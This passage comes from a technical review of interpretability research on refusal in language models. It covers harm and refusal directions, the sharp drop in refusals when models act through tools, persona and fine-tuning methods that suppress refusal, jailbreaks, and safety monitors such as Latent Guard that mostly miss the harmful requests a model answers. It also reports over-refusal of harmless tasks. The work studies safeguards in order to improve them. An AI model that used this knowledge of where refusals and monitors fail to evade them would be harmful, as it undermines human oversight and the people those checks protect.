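Steering gave more direct evidence. Adding $\psi$ made the model refuse harmful requests it had answered and, at greater strength, a request about baking cookies. Subtracting it made the model answer requests it had refused. Mann and colleagues then used a binary search to find the strength at which a reply changed from an answer to a refusal. They found no intermediate behaviour, however closely they narrowed the range, and suggest the model contains components that switch on abruptly.

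A binary search would find a sharp boundary in almost any model, though. The researchers use keywords to classify each reply as a refusal or not. If the model always writes its most probable next word, its reply switches at an exact strength, even when the probability of refusing rises smoothly. Sampling many replies at each strength and plotting the share of refusals would show whether $w_s$ is really small.

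The strength needed also varied a lot between prompts. Mann and colleagues think this compensates for differences in how strongly the model initially represented each prompt as harmful. If so, that initial level plus the amount added should come to about the same total for every prompt. They don't report this total, so a threshold that differs between prompts would explain the results equally well.

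### The same requests with tools

The best evidence that the threshold depends on the setting comes from Rodríguez and colleagues, who gave eight open models the same requests in conversation and with software tools. The requests came from AgentHarm, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents in which each harmful task comes with the functions needed to carry it out. The researchers kept the text of each request fixed and changed the system prompt, the available tools and a closing instruction in steps:

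- In plain conversation, the model had no tools and was to answer in prose.
- With an agent prompt, the system prompt described the model as an autonomous assistant with tools, but no tools were present.
- With visible tools, the model could see the functions, but the closing instruction still asked for prose.
- With tool use, the closing instruction told the model to carry out the task by calling the functions.

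Each closing instruction had three wordings, with eight replies sampled for each wording. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Plain conversation | Agent prompt | Visible tools | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
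| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.8% | 98.1% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |

Refusal rates fell in every model between plain conversation and tool use, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. The agent prompt alone had little effect. Much of the drop occurred once the models could see the functions, even though the closing instruction still asked for prose. Because the system prompt in that condition conflicted with this instruction by telling the models to use their tools, Rodríguez and colleagues also tested a version without the sentence about using tools. Refusal rates still fell by 6.4 to 38.9 points.

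A model's refusal rate in conversation was a poor guide to its behaviour with tools. Qwen3 32B refused 96.8% of harmful requests in conversation but 29.5% when it used tools, and Gemma 4 12B's rate fell from 93.5% to 78.0%.

Some of the fall may come from how the researchers counted refusals. When the model had tools, they checked whether it called one of the functions that the harmful task required. In conversation, they had a language model judge the replies. A second judge agreed with the first on 67.5% to 95% of a sample, depending on the model, and agreed least on Ministral.

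A model without tools may also decline a task because it can't send an email or search a database. Rodríguez and colleagues didn't count replies that mentioned only missing tools as refusals, but they did count refusals that gave no reason. These unexplained refusals made up 65% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to harmful requests in plain conversation. By the same criteria, the model also refused about 32% of the harmless tasks, so its 94.1% refusal rate probably includes some refusals that had little to do with harm. Qwen3 8B mentioned harm in about 96% of its replies to harmful requests, so missing tools can't explain much of the fall in its refusal rate to 53.7%.

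Llama's 9.6% also depends on the length of the interaction. When the models worked through AgentHarm tasks over several turns, Llama 3.1 8B ended 31.6% of the harmful ones by refusing, compared with 7.5% in a single turn on the same larger set of tasks. The other seven models' rates differed by about 7 points at most between the two settings.

The researchers repeated the comparison on 250 scenarios in which a user asks the model to send someone's private information to a person who shouldn't have it. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99.6% of these requests in conversation and 0.4% with tools. With tools, refusal rates fell by 8 and 11 points for the two Gemma models and by 4 points for GPT-OSS-20B, though this last drop may be chance. The effect also appears outside AgentHarm, but its size varies greatly between models.

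### Harm readings with tools

A harm direction taken from conversation still separated harmful from harmless tool requests, with an AUC of 0.758 to 0.913 across the eight models, so tools had not stopped the models from detecting harm. The lowest AUC was GPT-OSS-20B's, which means that harmful requests scored higher than harmless ones about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-OSS-20B's direction was also the least accurate within conversation, at 0.811, so the change of setting explains only part of its weakness.

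AUC depends only on the order of the readings, so it can stay high even if every reading falls. Harmful requests can then still score above harmless ones while dropping below the refusal threshold, as may happen in less common languages. In the seven models that aren't mixtures of experts, 81% to 100% of requests had a lower reading with tools, and the average fall was 0.69 to 1.25 standard deviations.

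Rodríguez and colleagues therefore compared refusal rates with tools and in conversation at matching harm readings. With tools, refusal rose steeply as the reading increased. In conversation, it changed fairly little, because the models refused most harmful requests whatever their reading. Among the third of requests with the lowest readings, refusal was 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in conversation. The difference was smaller among the requests with the highest readings.

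All eight models had a higher refusal threshold with tools than in conversation. In five of them, the conversation threshold was below the harmfulness reading of every harmful request, so the data show only that it was low. A low threshold would also help explain why the models refused about 23% to 61% of the harmless tasks in conversation, although some of those refusals probably happened because the tools were missing.

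Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that tools change how a model turns perceived harm into refusal and don't reduce the harm it perceives. They note that the activations moved about as far along random directions as along the harm direction, so the fall in harm readings isn't specific to harm. But if later layers use the harm reading to decide whether to refuse, a lower reading should make refusal less likely, however far the activations move in other directions. The results fit a combination of lower readings and a higher threshold for refusal, and the comparison at matching readings suggests that the higher threshold explains much of the drop in refusals.

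This comparison assumes that the same reading means the same amount of perceived harm in both settings, which is uncertain because the harm directions for conversation and tool use differ. The models also seem to compute the readings partly with different neurons. In the seven models, disabling the late MLP neurons that contributed most specifically to the harm reading in one setting lowered that reading more than disabling the neurons specific to the other setting. Disabling attention heads had no consistent effect of this kind. A reading on a common axis may therefore miss some of the harm that a model perceives in one setting. A useful check would be to ask the model whether each request could cause harm, as in the reply inversion task, both with and without tools.

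Rodríguez and colleagues don't establish why tools have this effect. One possible explanation is that training for tool use may reward models for calling functions, while safety training may consist mostly of conversations.

### Refusal and persona

The role a model plays can also change how often it refuses. In June 2026, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* tested a direction for a compliant persona, computed from prompts that told the model to be compliant and prompts that told it to be the opposite. Adding this direction to the activations at layer 20 lowered the refusal rate on 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 69.0% to 31.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

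The researchers classified 56.2% of Llama's replies under steering as degenerate, meaning incoherent or partial, and 42.2% as compliant. The steering therefore damaged the model as well as reducing refusals, so the fall of about 96 points overstates how willing a compliant persona made Llama to help.

The paper argues that the persona blocks the expression of refusal in late layers, after the model has computed it. Its strongest evidence is that removing the persona direction at layer 20 restored Llama's refusal rate to 96.8%, while removing a random direction had no effect. But the researchers had added the persona direction at that same layer, so removing it there mostly undid that change. Removing it at layer 18 did nothing because they hadn't added it yet. Removing it at layer 22 restored the refusal rate to 85.9%, and at layer 24 to 49.8%. The results at layers 22 and 24 suggest that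 the persona direction continues to matter for a few layers after it is added, but the experiment can't show which layers an ordinary persona would affect.

Adding the refusal direction back gave some support for an effect in the later layers. Adding it at layer 14 did not restore refusal, but adding it at layer 22 raised Llama's refusal rate to 42.8%, and adding it at both layers 22 and 24 raised the rate to 65.5%. The cosine similarity between the persona and refusal directions was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so the persona direction isn't simply the refusal direction reversed.

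The main results don't include harm readings. The experiment made its change at layer 20, so by design it couldn't have affected any harm signal in earlier layers. An ordinary instruction to play a compliant character is present from the start of the prompt and could change how the model interprets a request. Measuring the harm reading and the refusal rate under such instructions would show whether a persona lowers the reading or raises the level of harm at which the model refuses.

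### Refusals without perceived harm

Over-refusal is harder to explain with a threshold on harm alone. In Zhao and colleagues' grouping experiment, harmless requests that Llama 2 refused had low harm scores at the last instruction token, and many harmful requests that it answered had high scores.

No single threshold could produce this pattern. If Llama 2 refused every request with a score above some value, the refused harmless requests would have to score higher than the answered harmful ones. A different setting can't explain it either, because all the requests used the same template. Something besides the measured harm must affect refusal, and the alarming words in over-refused requests are an obvious candidate. A simple extension of the curve adds a term for such words:

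$$P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r + c\,q - \tau_s)/w_s}}$$

where $q$ measures the alarming wording and $c$ its influence. If the threshold is 4, a harmless request with a reading of 1 would still lead to a refusal more than half the time if $c\,q$ exceeded 3.

The score may underestimate how strongly the model represents the over-refused requests as harmful, because the harmless examples used to compute it included similar XSTest questions. It is also measured at only one position, so the model might still have represented the requests as harmful later, while processing the template.

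### Training a model to comply

If refusal and perceived harm come from partly different mechanisms, training might change one without the other. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to answer harmful requests that weren't in the training data, but those requests' harm scores barely changed, however many examples the researchers used.

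This fits a higher refusal threshold much better than a loss of perceived harm. A plausible reason is that training rewarded the models only for producing a different reply, and a small change in later computation could produce one without erasing information about the request.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned model's activations at the decision position for harmful requests it now answered and for harmless requests. Adding the difference to the activations for harmless requests still caused refusals, though somewhat fewer as the number of training examples grew. The model had evidently kept much of its mechanism for refusing. The experiment used small, narrow training sets, so longer training or training aimed at the harm signal itself could have a larger effect on the readings.

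Studies disagree about whether jailbreaks also leave perceived harm unchanged. Mann and colleagues argue that successful jailbreaks lower it below the refusal threshold. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal while the harm signal stays high, whereas others lower both. The choice of token may explain part of the disagreement. Mann and colleagues measured perceived harm at the final input token, where the refusal signal is probably strong, while Zhao and colleagues measured it at the last instruction token.

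### Latent Guard

If a model's harm score stays high even when it complies, the score could be used to detect harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard on this idea. They computed the two centres for their harm score from 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Latent Guard averages a new request's score over the layers and flags the request if the average is positive. It uses activations that the model computes anyway, so it needs no second model and can flag a request before the reply begins.

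The researchers compared Latent Guard with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. The table gives the percentage of requests that each detector classified correctly, with Latent Guard first. The test sets differ between columns because they depend on which requests each chat model answered or refused.

| Test requests | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, persuasion | 41.6 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
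| Jailbreaks, templates | 100.0 / 76.0 | 100.0 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Jailbreaks, suffixes | 100.0 / 100.0 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100.0 / 97.8 |
| Other harmful requests that the model answered | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |
| Harmless requests that the model refused | 100.0 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |

Latent Guard did better than Llama Guard in eleven of the fifteen comparisons, worse in three and equally well in one. Its advantage was largest on persuasion prompts, where it caught 75.0% on Qwen 2 and Llama Guard caught 17.8%. On template prompts for the same model, it caught 53.5% and Llama Guard caught 91.4%. On Llama 2, it easily beat Llama Guard on persuasion prompts but still missed most of them, which suggests that the harm reading was low for those it missed.

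These percentages can't be compared directly across detectors, because Zhao and colleagues didn't set the detectors to produce the same number of false alarms. A detector that flagged everything would score 100% on all four harmful rows. The harmless row partly checks for this, but its requests come from the same collection as some of Latent Guard's harmless examples.

Latent Guard did worse on ToxicChat, a set of real user messages. Its Qwen 2 version correctly classified 80.1% of safe messages and 34.0% of unsafe ones, and its Llama 3 version 83.5% and 31.7%, compared with 92.6% and 47.2% for Llama Guard. Latent Guard's Llama 2 version caught 72.7% of the unsafe messages but also flagged most of the safe ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute the poor results to the narrow range of examples used to compute the two centres, so Latent Guard seems better suited to a known type of request than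 to general use.

### What monitors add to refusal

A safety monitor is most useful on harmful requests that the model would answer, because flagging a request that the model refuses anyway prevents little. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) therefore measured separately how well monitors detect the harmful requests that the model answers and those it refuses.

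The study used several versions of each of 647 harmful requests, all with the same intent. Karne sampled eight replies to each version from Gemma 4 31B and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. Depending on the version, the model answered 340, 71 or 12 of the 647. It refused 344 requests in one version but answered them in another. For 297 of these, two automated graders both rated at least one answer as harmful, so most of the compliance wasn't a safe response to an altered request.

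Karne tested seven monitors, each set to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary user prompts. Four were text classifiers, two were probes on Gemma's activations, and one was a reimplementation of Latent Guard. The table shows how many harmful requests they caught in the version that Gemma answered most often.

| Monitor | Caught among refused requests | Caught among answered requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
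| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% |

Every monitor did better on requests that Gemma refused. Latent Guard correctly flagged about 200 requests that Gemma refused in every sample and 80 that Gemma answered, so roughly seven in ten of its correct flags were on refused requests. The paper's title fits GPT-OSS-Safeguard less well in this version, because about half of that monitor's correct flags were on requests that Gemma answered.

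Latent Guard had an AUC of 0.83 on these requests but caught only 24% of the answered ones. The AUC averages over all cut-offs and over refused and answered requests together, whereas a monitor in use needs a strict cut-off so that false alarms don't block many ordinary users. Even when Karne allowed 10% false alarms, the harm reading was below the cut-off for half of the answered requests and 14% of the refused ones.

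### Why the monitors and the model fail together

Karne also took harm readings at the last instruction token and refusal readings at the decision position. Both readings are in units of the standard deviation among ordinary prompts, and each row shows one version of the requests.

| Requests answered | Harm reading, refused | Harm reading, answered | Refusal reading, refused | Refusal reading, answered |
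|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | 3.06 | 1.22 | 6.27 | 2.51 |
| 71 | 3.86 | 1.54 | 7.49 | 3.09 |
| 12 | 4.90 | 1.52 | 8.26 | 2.89 |

Latent Guard's cut-off was at a harm reading of 2.11, between the averages for refused and answered requests, so it tended to miss the requests that the model answered. The answered requests had similar average harm readings in all three versions, even though their number rose from 12 to 340. We would expect this if the refusal threshold stayed roughly the same and more requests fell below it. The refused and answered requests also overlapped somewhat. In the first row, 34% of the refused requests were below the cut-off and 24% of the answered ones were above it.

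When the 344 requests went from a version that Gemma refused to one that it answered, their harm readings also fell, by 3.80 on average, and their refusal readings fell by 5.70. In the tool experiments, however, models complied at harm readings that would have led to a refusal in conversation. Whether perceived harm and refusal fall together therefore depends on what changes.

It is less certain that Gemma represented the requests as less harmful. Human annotators confirmed that the requests kept the same intent, but the harm direction came from 200 examples and may capture only the more obvious signs of harm. The model could represent the remaining harm along another direction. The probes, trained on 3,000 examples, missed about as many of the answered requests as Latent Guard did, so the small sample is probably not the whole explanation. The harm readings come from one model, although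 Karne reports that the main results on monitors also hold for Qwen3 32B.

Combining monitors helped little, because they tended to miss the same requests. With total false alarms held at 1%, flagging a request when either of two monitors flagged it never beat using the best single monitor. Averaging two monitors' scores beat the best single monitor for only one of the 21 pairs.

Additional training was more effective. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on several versions of both harmful and harmless requests, which raised its detection of answered requests in a held-out set from 24% to 89%. Inside the classifier, the gap between the harm readings of answered and refused requests shrank from 0.72 to 0.12 standard deviations. But the classifier also wrongly flagged 9.4% of XSTest's harmless questions, up from 0.4%. Training for better detection can therefore change a harm reading, even though fine-tuning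 a chat model to comply left its reading almost unchanged.

A monitor based on the harm reading should be more useful when the model has tools, because many harmful requests then keep a fairly high reading but the model complies anyway. Neither study tested this, but the AUCs that Rodríguez and colleagues report allow a rough estimate of how many harmful requests a monitor would catch. If harmful and harmless readings are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.913 corresponds to catching about 34% of harmful requests at a 1% false alarm rate, and an AUC of 0.758 to about 9%. The cut-off would also have to be set using tool requests, because tools lower the readings and a cut-off from ordinary conversation would miss even more harmful requests.
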